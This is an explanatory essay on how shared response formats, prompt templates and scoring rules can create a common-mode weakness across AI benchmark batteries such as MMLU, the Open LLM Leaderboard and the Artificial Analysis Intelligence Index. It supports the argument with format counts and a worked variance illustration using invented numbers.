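# Shared formats as a common weakness of AI benchmark batteries

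## What is a benchmark battery, and how could all its tests share one weakness?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the items to a model and treat the share it gets right as a measure of something they cannot observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning or knowledge of the law. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated each one as a task and a metric that together stand for a "phenomenon". In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether an answer matches the key exactly. The problems are a sample from a much larger set that could have been written, so researchers are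 always making an inference when they conclude from a high score that a model is good at reasoning.

Because a single benchmark tests only a narrow range of material, people often judge models by a benchmark battery, a set of benchmarks on different subjects whose scores they average or read together. A composite score is the single number produced by combining those scores. The word "battery" comes from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) recounts how decades of research in that field produced a large battery of tests to isolate the separate components of human cognition.

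*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the best-known example for language models. MMLU is treated as a single benchmark but works as a battery, with 15,908 questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, averaged 43.9% across the subjects. It scored 69% on US foreign policy but only 26% on college chemistry, where blind guessing would give 25%.

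Newer composites combine whole benchmarks. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, which average to its overall score of 26. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, which gives more credit for success on harder benchmarks. The group likens the result to an IQ score.

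### The argument for breadth

A developer who wants a good result on one test can try a hundred small changes to the training recipe and keep the ones that raise the score. After a while, the recipe suits the test better than it suits the subject being tested. By 2011, researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error in simulated environments, were calling this "environment overfitting". *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) explains it as doing well in one environment while falling short across the wider range of environments that matter.

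The obvious remedy is to test many subjects at once. Exploiting a quirk of the chemistry questions won't help a model with the history questions, and a trick that adds 20 points to one subject out of 57 adds only about a third of a point to the average. Hendrycks and colleagues made a version of this argument. Models could by then attempt a new task after seeing a handful of examples, without a separate training set for each task. This made it possible to assemble a diverse collection of tests and stop models from scoring well by using "spurious cues", features of a dataset that happen to predict the answer. Two years later, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) also put coverage first, but it defined its test scenarios by task, domain and language, without treating response format as a separate dimension.

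All this assumes that the tests' errors are independent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the measurement theory behind this assumption. Several measures of the same ability should share a signal that comes from the ability, while each has its own errors. Averaging the measures helps because the separate errors partly cancel and the signal does not. But an error common to all the measures also survives averaging, and nobody can distinguish it from the signal by looking at the composite score.

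### Two guidance units, one fault

Engineers have long experience with defences that rest on this premise. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, the units that measure a rocket's attitude and movement, and the on-board computer would switch to the spare if the active one failed. Both units had the same hardware and ran the same software, which came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and a number related to that speed grew too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit integer. The failed conversion raised an error, and the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. When the active unit stopped, the computer could not switch to the spare, because the spare had stopped one 72-millisecond data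 cycle earlier "for the same reason" (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The Board described both units as healthy when they switched themselves off. The designers had prepared for random hardware faults, which tend to affect only one unit at a time. A spare is a good defence against those faults, but it added no protection against a mistake in the software that both units shared.

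This is a common-mode failure. *Item C-13*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), applies the term to identical components in identical or nearly identical conditions. The NRC's criteria for the closely related "common-cause failure" include a single shared cause and a coupling mechanism, the link through which the cause reaches every component.

In a benchmark battery, the link could be the format. MMLU's 57 subjects differ from one another, unlike the guidance units, and that diversity protects the average against a fault in any one subject, such as a leaked history paper. But every subject uses questions with four options, answered by letter. A model that can pick the right letter without knowing the answer could score higher in all 57. That would be a common-mode weakness, a single cause that pushes the results of several supposedly independent tests in the same direction.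 It would be harder to notice than the loss of the rocket, because it would produce good scores in every subject, as a better model would.

### Three things that tests can share

"Format" can refer to at least three separate choices. The response format is the form the answer must take, such as an option letter, true or false, a short final answer or free text. The prompt template is the fixed wording and layout used for every item in a benchmark. The scoring rule is the procedure for marking the model's output right or wrong. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that results depend on the response format and the scoring procedure as well as on what the question is about.

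Hendrycks and colleagues used the same response format, template and scoring rule for all of MMLU. The response format was a letter from A to D. The template opened with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, added up to five solved examples, and ended with "Answer:". The scoring rule, known as label scoring, counted whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability as its choice.

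Each of these can change independently of the others. Replacing "Question:" with "Q:" or "A." with "(A)" changes only the template. For a multilingual test related to MMLU, Artificial Analysis keeps the four-option response format but uses a different scoring rule, in which a program finds the letter in the model's written reply.

The science question below shows the differences. It is adapted from an example in *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024). *OLMES*, a proposed standard for running such tests, uses the example to contrast multiple choice with cloze scoring.

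| Version | What the model receives | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which material makes up most of Earth's core? A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma, D. quartz | The letter B |
| Cloze | The same question, without the options, followed by "Answer:" | "iron" is a more probable continuation than "basalt", "magma" or "quartz" |
| Short final answer | The same question, with an instruction to reply in a word or two | The reply matches "iron" |
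| Free text | A request to describe what Earth's core is made of | A human or model grader finds that the description names iron as the main material |

These are matched items, meaning they have the same question and correct answer but different formats. The formats make different demands on a model. When the prompt lists the options, a model that has learned nothing about the core's composition can still rule out quartz and basalt as ordinary rocks of the crust and guess between the other two. Under cloze scoring, the prompt leaves out the options, so the model can't compare them. But the scorer still considers only four candidates, so a blind guess still succeeds a quarter of the time.

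Cloze scoring also has a complication of its own. A long answer tends to have a lower probability than a short one, simply because it contains more words to predict. Evaluators therefore adjust. One common adjustment takes the logarithm of the answer's probability given the question and divides it by the number of characters:

score(answer) = ln P(answer | question) / number of characters

Another adjustment divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability after "Answer:" alone, so that a phrase doesn't score higher just for being common. Gu and colleagues found that the best adjustment varies by benchmark. No adjustment works for an option like "none of the above", which means nothing unless the prompt lists the other options.

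Short-answer questions give neither the model nor the scorer a list of options, so guessing rarely works. But strict matching can reject a correct answer for its wording, such as "an iron and nickel alloy". Free text is closest to how people use these systems, but it is the hardest format to score. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because it is simple to mark, writing that generated language is notoriously difficult to evaluate and has no standard metric. Their paper both made the case for breadth and put every subject into one format.

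### Format skill, contamination and general ability

Format skill is any ability that raises scores in one format without raising success on the same content in another. Examples include ruling out implausible options and replying with a bare letter when the scorer expects one. A model that lacks the skill can lose marks even when it has the required knowledge, so a format can lower scores as well as raise them. Bean and colleagues point out that about a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require specific output formats, which can themselves be difficult for models.

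*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) distinguishes three causes of rising benchmark scores: models have truly improved, models have trained on the benchmarks, and multiple choice lets models exploit the structure of the test. The second is contamination, the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) points out that contamination makes it unclear whether a better score reflects the ability being tested or memory of the test.

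It is a grey area when a model has seen thousands of problems in the style of a benchmark but none of the actual test items. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a case of this "task contamination", and suggests that a model that has seen 10,000 GSM8K-style problems may solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe a wider set of practices, including putting question-and-answer templates into the training data. They regard these practices as acceptable or at least unavoidable, and quite unlike training on leaked test items. Such training is also one plausible way for a model to acquire format skill.

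Two changes to a test help to tell the explanations apart. Suppose a model scores 80% on a multiple-choice geology test. If the score comes from contamination, it should fall on new multiple-choice questions of the same difficulty, whereas format skill would still help. If the examiner instead keeps the old questions and removes the options, format skill stops helping, though the model may still recall a memorised answer. A model that knows geology should still score well after either change. Real results are harder to interpret, because one model can have all three advantages and the new format may require a skill of its own.

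General ability is a harder explanation to rule out, because it also raises many scores at once. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. Even benchmarks from different categories had a median of 0.68. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* interprets this pattern as a single dominant dimension of general capability, which may well be right. But a skill common to many of the tests would also make their rankings agree, so correlation alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

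Format skill can change the ranking of models only if it raises some models' scores more than others. If it added ten points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same, but the scores would still mislead anyone who compared them with a human score, such as the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts on MMLU.

Published scores for two of Meta's Llama models, collected by Gu and colleagues, show that a format can affect models unevenly. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, Llama2-13B scored 59.4% and Llama3-8B 60.2% under cloze scoring. With the questions posed as multiple choice, they scored 67.6% and 78.6%, so the gap grew from 0.8 points to 11. The cloze scores come from a public leaderboard and the others from Llama 3's own documentation, so the test set-ups may differ in other ways too. It is also unclear from these scores whether multiple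 choice overstates what the newer model knows or cloze scoring understates it.

### What would have to be true

For a shared format to defeat the protection that breadth offers, three claims have to hold together.

The argument assumes, among other things, that the tests in a battery share a format. This is true of MMLU, whose tests are all multiple choice. But multiple choice appears in only 40% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, and in none of the nine evaluations in the current Intelligence Index. In newer batteries, any shared format would have to be something other than multiple choice.

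Format skill must also exist and be large enough to matter. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gave models the same problems twice, once with answer options and once without them, requiring the models to compute the answer in code. Accuracy was 12 to 39 points lower without the options, depending on the model and on whether problems with faulty answer keys were included.

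The remaining claim is that the skill affects many scores together. A large effect in one field isn't enough to show this. Eliminating bad options might work well in history, where a wrong answer can look absurd, but hardly at all in algebra, where every option is a number of about the right size. The skill would then affect only some tests, and a battery covering many fields would dilute its effect, as it does with other weaknesses limited to a few tests.

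## How many formats do today's batteries use?

How common a shared format is depends on the battery and on the counting method. A researcher can count whole benchmarks, their subtasks, or the weight each carries in the composite score. A test can count as multiple choice if it was written with answer options, or only if the model sees them. Published shares rarely come with these details, and for one well-known leaderboard the counting method changes the share from 67% to 94%.

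### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, evaluated more than 11,000 models on its Open LLM Leaderboard between 2023 and the leaderboard's retirement. Each model's main score was its average over six benchmarks. The first version used a testing library from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, according to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* Dataku's blog post *The LLM leaderboard is dead, long live the leaderboard* lists that version's six benchmarks. Hugging Face replaced all six in a second version in June 2024 and documented how many answer choices each new test has.

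| Version | Test | What the model received | How the leaderboard marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ARC-Challenge | A science question without its options | Compared the probabilities of the answer texts |
| 1 | HellaSwag | The start of an everyday scene | Compared the probabilities of four endings |
| 1 | MMLU | An exam question with four lettered options | Compared the probabilities of the four letters |
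| 1 | TruthfulQA | A question that invites a common misconception, without options | Measured how much probability went to true answers |
| 1 | Winogrande | A sentence with an ambiguous gap | Compared two ways of filling the gap |
| 1 | GSM8K | A word problem | Matched the final number in the written solution |
| 2 | BBH | Puzzles with 2 to 19 possible answers | Compared the probabilities of the answers |
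| 2 | GPQA | A graduate-level science question with four options | Compared the probabilities of the options |
| 2 | MuSR | A story of about 1,000 words and a question with 2 to 5 options | Compared the probabilities of the options |
| 2 | MMLU-Pro | An exam question with ten options | Compared the probabilities of the options |
| 2 | MATH (hardest level) | A competition problem | Matched the final answer in the written solution |
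| 2 | IFEval | Writing instructions, such as including a given keyword | Checked by program whether the text obeyed |

Five of the first six tests came with answer options, but only MMLU's prompt listed them. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag also have four options per item, but the leaderboard used cloze scoring for both. Skill at comparing listed options could therefore raise only one of the six scores. For all five tests, the software compared the probabilities of ready-made answers, so the model never had to write one.

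Version 2 moved towards listed options. GPQA, MuSR, MMLU-Pro and most of the BBH puzzles print the options in the prompt, and even an object-counting puzzle became a choice between 19 numbers. Skill at choosing from a list could now help on four of the six tests.

Hugging Face made the change mainly to address other faults. According to its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, some scores had begun to show overfitting to particular tests, notably GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which had ended up in training sets, and MMLU contained errors. One complaint concerned format. The GSM8K set-up treated a colon as the end of the model's answer, so a reply that opened with "Let's work through this:" would have been cut off there, and wordy models lost marks they deserved.

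### Why multiple choice spread

In that announcement, Fourrier, Habib and colleagues also gave their criteria for the new tests. They considered multiple choice generally fair across models. For tests where models write their answers, they wanted either a tightly constrained answer format, as in MATH, or an unambiguous way to extract and mark the answer.

Schools and armies had adopted multiple choice for much the same reasons. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace it to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914 as an efficient measure of comprehension. The US Army tried it on a large scale in 1917. Marking by hand remained the bottleneck until Benjamin Wood and Reynold Johnson worked with IBM on marking machines. Language researchers later used these human exams to test their programs.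 Once companies began to advertise their models with the results, researchers had another reason to write more tests of the same kind.

The format is even cheaper to use with language models. Under label scoring, the model writes nothing, and any two laboratories that mark the same output will agree. These savings add up in a large battery. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) estimate that testing a single model on a broad battery can cost more than $10,000 or 4,000 hours of processor time. Free-text answers add the cost of a human or model grader, whose marks may be wrong.

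### Tracing the published shares

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* reports that multiple choice makes up 32% of the tasks in HELM (the battery introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*), 66% of those in Meta's announcement of Llama 3.1, and three of the four datasets in OpenAI's post on its o1-preview model. The paper gives no counting method. Balepur and colleagues had published the HELM figure some months earlier, along with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-4 documentation and 79% for the Open LLM Leaderboard.

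The HELM figure is roughly right. Both papers cite Perlitz and colleagues, who describe 16 core scenarios. Four of these (25%) are standard multiple choice: MMLU, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA. Including BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, raises the share to 31%. A smaller edition, HELM Lite, has a similar mix. Of the ten scenarios that *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) lists, three are multiple choice and five require a short answer, such as a name or a number. The other two cover legal tasks and translation.

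On the second Open LLM Leaderboard, four of the six benchmarks, or 67%, have a fixed set of choices. Hugging Face lists 24 subtasks for BBH and three for MuSR, and counting each one separately raises the share to 29 out of 31, or 94%. The 79% from Balepur and colleagues seems to come from counting BBH's subtasks separately but leaving out some with fixed labels such as "yes" and "no", which their definition of multiple choice excludes.

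The company announcements are harder to match. The full results table in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) has seven datasets. GPQA Diamond and MMLU are entirely multiple choice, while MMMU and MathVista, which ask about images, mix multiple choice with short answers. The other three are two sets of competition mathematics with short final answers and a series of programming contests. At most four of the seven use multiple choice, so "three of four" may describe just one of the post's charts. For Llama 3.1, *The State of the Art Is Open* counts 16 public benchmarks in the comparison. Ten of 16 would be 62.5% and eleven would be 68.75%, so the 66% must be based on a different list or unit of counting.

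Multiple choice therefore makes up between a quarter and a third of HELM and at least two-thirds of the second leaderboard. The two batteries were popular at about the same time, but skill at choosing from listed options would have affected a model's average far more on the second leaderboard than on HELM.

### How people actually use the models

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* compares these shares with real use, where it puts multiple-choice queries at 7.2%. That figure no longer matches its original source, *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which studied 94,145 pieces of conversation with ChatGPT that users had chosen to share through a browser extension. GPT-4 labelled the task in each piece. Three graduate students then checked 100 of the labels and judged none incorrect.

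Ouyang and colleagues found that almost all the requests called for free-form text. Help with writing accounted for 21.3% and help with code for 19.9%. By contrast, question answering and text classification made up more than two-thirds of a comparison group of 2,911 public datasets.

The 7.2% is Balepur and colleagues' estimate of how often people ask a model to judge something that already exists. They added this work's figures for evaluation requests (4.3%) and comparison requests (2.9%). In one evaluation request from the original study, a user wants a résumé scored out of 100 against a set of rules, which is very different from picking a letter from A to D. Real multiple-choice queries are therefore probably much rarer than 7.2%.

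That gap is a good reason to doubt that a multiple-choice battery predicts usefulness, but it is weaker evidence of a common-mode weakness. A test can look nothing like daily use and still rank models correctly if the models that pick the right letter also write the best answers.

### Formats across 445 benchmarks

The review by Bean and colleagues is the most systematic source that looks beyond a few famous batteries. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, used a language model to discard plainly irrelevant papers, and had 29 experts read and code the rest. Many benchmarks use more than one format, so the shares in the middle column add up to more than 100%.

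| Feature | Benchmarks that use it | Benchmarks that use only this |
|---|---|---|
| *Response format* | | |
| Free response | 46.4% | 17.8% |
| Multiple choice | 40.0% | 18.5% |
| Short answer of a few words | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| Structured output, such as JSON | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| *Scoring* | | |
| Exact matching | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Partial credit for near matches | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| A language model as judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
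| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Each response format appears in fewer than half of the benchmarks in the review, so ten picked at random would probably give a reasonable mixture. But people who assemble batteries don't choose at random, and because at least 58% of the benchmarks use a single response format, a battery's variety depends on which ones they choose. The review also counts every benchmark once, however often it is run, so MMLU has the same weight as a benchmark that nobody has run since its publication.

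Scoring is much more uniform. Four in five benchmarks use exact matching, which works equally well for an option letter, a number or a one-word answer. A battery with no multiple-choice questions could still score nearly every answer by comparing it with one expected string.

The percentages are approximate. When a second expert read 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Bean and colleagues also note that their search misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review, as they did with several of the most prominent tests of 2026.

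### The position in late 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows how quickly a battery can change. Version 3.0, which ranked GPT-5.2 near the top, still included the multiple-choice tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, according to the news site Aigazine. In version 4.0, the company shifted from saturated knowledge tests, on which the best models had little left to gain, to harder business tasks, as *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the top score is 97%, according to Epoch AI's page *o1-preview*, which compares that model's results with the best to date.

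For each evaluation in the current version, 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis publishes the response type, scoring method and weight.

| Evaluation | Weight | What the model produces | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Files for a long business project | Model judges, using pass-or-fail checks and comparisons between submissions |
| FrontierCode | 15% | Changes to open-source software | Tests, and a rubric that a model judge applies |
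| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific work done in a terminal | Tests |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | An answer to a factual question | A model grader, with credit for not making up answers |
| Terminal-Bench | 10% | Computing work done in a terminal | Tests |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | An answer to an expert-level question | A model grader that compares it with the key |
| CritPt | 10% | A Python function, formula or number | The benchmark's own grading server |
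| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Actions in simulated business software | Programs that inspect the final state |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | A free-form answer about long documents | A model grader; every criterion must pass |

Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, now make up 60% of the Index by weight, and written answers make up the other 40%. Artificial Analysis classes none of the nine tests as multiple choice, although HLE-Diamond may contain a few such questions. Its makers refined it from Humanity's Last Exam, which was 24% multiple choice, according to Scale Labs. If HLE-Diamond kept that proportion, multiple-choice questions would make up about 2.4% of the Index. Artificial Analysis still runs two multiple-choice tests, one multilingual and one with images, but leaves them out of the Index.

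This became possible partly because models can now grade answers. A model grader can accept a correct answer in unexpected wording, which weakens the old case for multiple-choice questions. However, the new tests take a lot of computation. An agent may take up to 500 turns on a single AA-Briefcase task, and the judging uses panels of three models.

The nine evaluations require more varied output than MMLU's 57 subjects, but they still share some features. In AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and the two Terminal-Bench tests, which together make up 55% of the Index, the model works by issuing shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A model that handles these poorly will lose marks in business, coding and science at once. Some of that loss is deserved, since real work of this kind also uses shell commands, but the rest is closer to a pure matter of format. In AA-Briefcase,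 for instance, the model must submit its files by calling a particular "finish" tool, and is warned in the prompt that nothing else will count.

AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, which together carry 30% of the weight, also share a grader, the model GPT-5.6 Luna. If it graded a certain style of answer leniently, models that write in that style could score higher on all three. The risk is greater for GDP.pdf, where the grader has to decide whether a long reply meets each of a list of criteria, than for the other two, where it has a correct answer to compare with.

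## Why does adding more subjects not cancel a shared skill?

Averaging many tests cancels errors that differ from test to test, but not an error they all share. If a model scores four points too high on all sixteen tests in a battery for the same reason, its average is also four points too high.

### Three parts of a score

The following is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real battery. Suppose that each score counts the points by which a model beats or trails the average model on that test, and that it is the sum of three parts:

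score = ability + format skill + specific part

Ability counts equally on every test, and format skill counts equally on every test in the same format. The specific part applies to one model on one test, perhaps because the model's training data included a lot of chemistry or the questions happened to suit it. A model with 12 points more ability than average, 3 points less format skill and a 5-point advantage in chemistry would score 14 points above average on the chemistry test.

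Psychologists have long worried about the middle part. They call it method variance, meaning differences between scores that come from how something is measured rather than what is measured. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) use a similar three-part sum for language models. They point out that ranking models on a leaderboard by a single score implicitly treats the method part as zero.

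Comparisons between models depend on how much the models differ on each part. Variance measures this as the average squared distance from the mean. The variance of a composite score follows from two rules. Adding independent quantities adds their variances, and multiplying a quantity by a fraction multiplies its variance by the square of that fraction.

Now take the average of n tests. Ability is in every score, so all of it passes into the average. If a share p of the tests use a certain format, the average contains p times the skill for that format, with a variance of p² times the original. Each specific part has a weight of 1/n, so its variance falls to 1/n² of what it was. There are n of these parts, and together they come to 1/n of the original variance. The total is:

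variance of the average = V(ability) + V(format) × (p₁² + p₂² + …) + V(specific) / n

This assumes that the parts are independent and that models differ equally in their skill at each format. The number of tests appears only in the last term. Adding subjects shrinks that term towards zero, but affects the format term only if the new tests change the mix of formats.

### Sixteen subjects in one format

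Suppose the standard deviations are 10 points for ability, 4 for format skill and 8 for the specific parts. Their squares, the variances, are then 100, 16 and 64.

| Battery | Ability | Format skill | Specific parts | Total | Format skill's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 test | 100 | 16 | 64 | 180 | 9% |
| 16 tests, one format | 100 | 16 | 4 | 120 | 13% |
| 16 tests, two formats, split 12 to 4 | 100 | 10 | 4 | 114 | 9% |
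| 16 tests, four formats, 4 tests each | 100 | 4 | 4 | 108 | 4% |

Averaging sixteen tests in the same format, instead of using one, raises ability's share of the variance from 56% to 83%. Format skill's share also rises, from 9% (16/180) to 13% (16/120), because averaging cancels most of the variance specific to each test but none of the variance from format skill. As a result, format skill grows from a fifth of the variance that doesn't come from ability to four-fifths. Even with an unlimited number of subjects, ability's share could never exceed 100/116, or 86%.

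*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports a ceiling of this kind in real data from tests of AI agents. In these tests, each model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. Some models do better with one scaffold and some with another. In the paper's formula, the variance from these differences shrinks only when scaffolds are added, just as the format term above shrinks only with a better mix of formats. The paper calculates how reliably each of nine benchmarks ranks the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. An endless supply of similar tasks would raise that reliability by at most 0.097. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. The exact figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

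Hardy and colleagues also found good evidence that breadth helps. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of drawing them all from one, raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Many advantages are specific to one benchmark, and a varied battery averages them out.

Averaging removes less error when more of the error is shared by everything being averaged. An extreme case comes from Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), combining the estimates of 30 AI agents reduced the error by a median of only 1 to 2%, depending on the data set. Independent and unbiased estimates would have reduced it by 57 to 85%. The agents' individual deviations were almost uncorrelated, so they canceled out, but nearly all the error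 was in the value that the estimates clustered around.

### Counting formats by their weight

With four formats in equal use, the format variance falls from 16 to 4, because a model that is good at one format may be bad at another. An uneven mix reduces it less. If twelve of the sixteen tests use one format and four use another, the squared shares are 0.5625 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.625, so the format variance is 16 × 0.625 = 10.

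A convenient summary is the effective number of formats:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Four equal formats give 4, but the 12-to-4 split gives only 1.6. Dividing the format variance by this number gives the format term. Political scientists use the same formula to weight parties by size when counting them, so that a few tiny parties don't make a two-party system look like a multiparty one.

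Applied to response formats, the formula gives 1 for MMLU and 2 for the second Open LLM Leaderboard, which has four tests in one format and two that each have their own. It gives between 2.6 and 2.8 for HELM Lite, depending on whether the legal and translation tasks count as one format or two.

Adding subjects can even make a battery slightly worse. Suppose someone adds twelve subjects to the 12-to-4 battery, all in its more common format. The specific term falls from 4 to 2.3, but the format term rises from 10 to 12.1, so the variance that doesn't come from ability rises from 14 to 14.4.

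### A gain that breadth does not dilute

The same arithmetic applies when a developer improves one model's format skill. Suppose extra practice with multiple choice adds six points to every multiple-choice score and nothing to the others. If three-quarters of the tests are multiple choice, the average rises by 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points, whether the battery has four tests or four hundred. By contrast, a six-point gain on a single test would add 1.5 points to an average of four tests and less than 0.4 to an average of sixteen.

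Adding tests also makes the 4.5 points more likely to decide the ranking. Suppose two models have the same ability and format skill until one gets this practice. With four tests, luck in the specific parts can easily hide the gain, and the practised model ranks higher about 79% of the time (if the specific parts follow a bell curve). With sixteen tests it ranks higher about 94% of the time, and with four hundred it almost always does, even though it knows no more than the other model.

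Ordinary error bars do not show the effect of a shared skill. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined 95% confidence intervals that account for the choice of items but not for the choice of prompt or judge. As the number of items grew, the intervals contained the true value less often. More items narrow the interval, but its centre still depends on the one prompt or judge the evaluator used. Only averaging over several prompts or judges reduces that part of the error. It can be small, however, and on MMLU Messing attributes 2.7% of the variance to prompt wording.

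### What a high correlation shows

In the illustration, a shared format raises the correlation between two tests from 0.56 to 0.64. The correlation is the variance the tests share divided by the total variance of one test, which is 180. Two tests in different formats share only ability, which gives 100/180. Two tests in the same format also share format skill, which raises this to 116/180.

A reader couldn't tell from the 0.64 alone whether format skill contributed to it, because the figure would be the same if ability had a variance of 116 and format skill didn't exist.

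Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues (2003), in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, used an equation of this form to show how large the problem can be in psychology. With typical values from earlier research on attitude questionnaires, two unrelated attitudes would still appear to correlate at 0.23.

Correlations between AI benchmarks are often higher than those in the illustration. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a mean correlation of 0.82 across eight well-known benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) reports 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro, which the second Open LLM Leaderboard scored the same way. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models, and presents this as strong evidence of a general capability.

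The factor may well be mostly ability, but it could have other causes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the dominant factor in the leaderboard data it analysed appeared to stand in for model size. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. It also argues that the scores would look much the same if there were no single underlying ability and developers were training many unrelated abilities at once.

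Reliability statistics also can't distinguish general ability from a format skill that every test shares. Psychologists distinguish omega total, the share of a total score's variance that comes from anything its items have in common, from omega hierarchical, the share that comes from one general factor. In *Motor action observation evaluation questionnaire*, a study of people with and without back pain, omega total was 0.915 and omega hierarchical was 0.548. For the sixteen-test battery with four formats, the true values would be 104/108 (0.96) and 100/108 (0.93). But if all sixteen tests use one format, format skill becomes part of the apparent general factor. Both statistics are then 116/120 (0.97), so the single-format battery looks more reliable even though its mix of formats is worse.

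*AI Cartography* (2026) points out that a composite score relies on the implicit assumption that items no longer correlate after accounting for ability. In the illustration, two tests in the same format would still correlate at 16/80, or 0.2, among models of equal ability. To check for this remaining correlation, a researcher needs tests in more than one format, so that they can compare pairs that share a format with pairs that don't. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did.

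In the illustration, however, the difference is less than 0.1, which a comparison of a few dozen models could easily miss. *ABCD* (2026) compared standard multiple-choice testing with a procedure meant to reduce answer-format bias, and most correlations between benchmarks barely changed. Agreement between a multilingual test and several English ones fell, as expected from the illustration, but agreement between GPQA and two easier tests rose.

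### Where the illustration breaks

The standard deviation of 4 points for format skill is an assumption, and the true figure could be close to zero. *Method Variance in Organizational Research* (2006) calls the belief that sharing a method automatically inflates correlations an urban legend. The algebra only shows what would follow if models differed in format skill.

Simple addition also fails near the top of the scale, since a model that scores 97% can't gain six points. Krakauer points out that differences between the leading models, whatever their cause, disappear as the models approach a benchmark's maximum. To allow for such limits, Hardy and colleagues used the logarithm of the odds of success instead of the percentage. On that scale, the same step raises one model from 50% to 56% but another only from 95% to 96%. Format skill would then add the most percentage points on tests of medium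 difficulty.

How much a format skill adds to a model's score can depend on how much the model knows, even well below the maximum score. Suppose a model can rule out two of the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, so half its guesses are right instead of a quarter. If it knows 40% of the answers, its score rises from 55% to 70%. If it knows 90%, its score rises from 92.5% to 95%. A format weakness can affect models just as unevenly. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models and found that, after overall skill, the strongest pattern in the results was a preference for certain answer letters. Most of that pattern came from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time.

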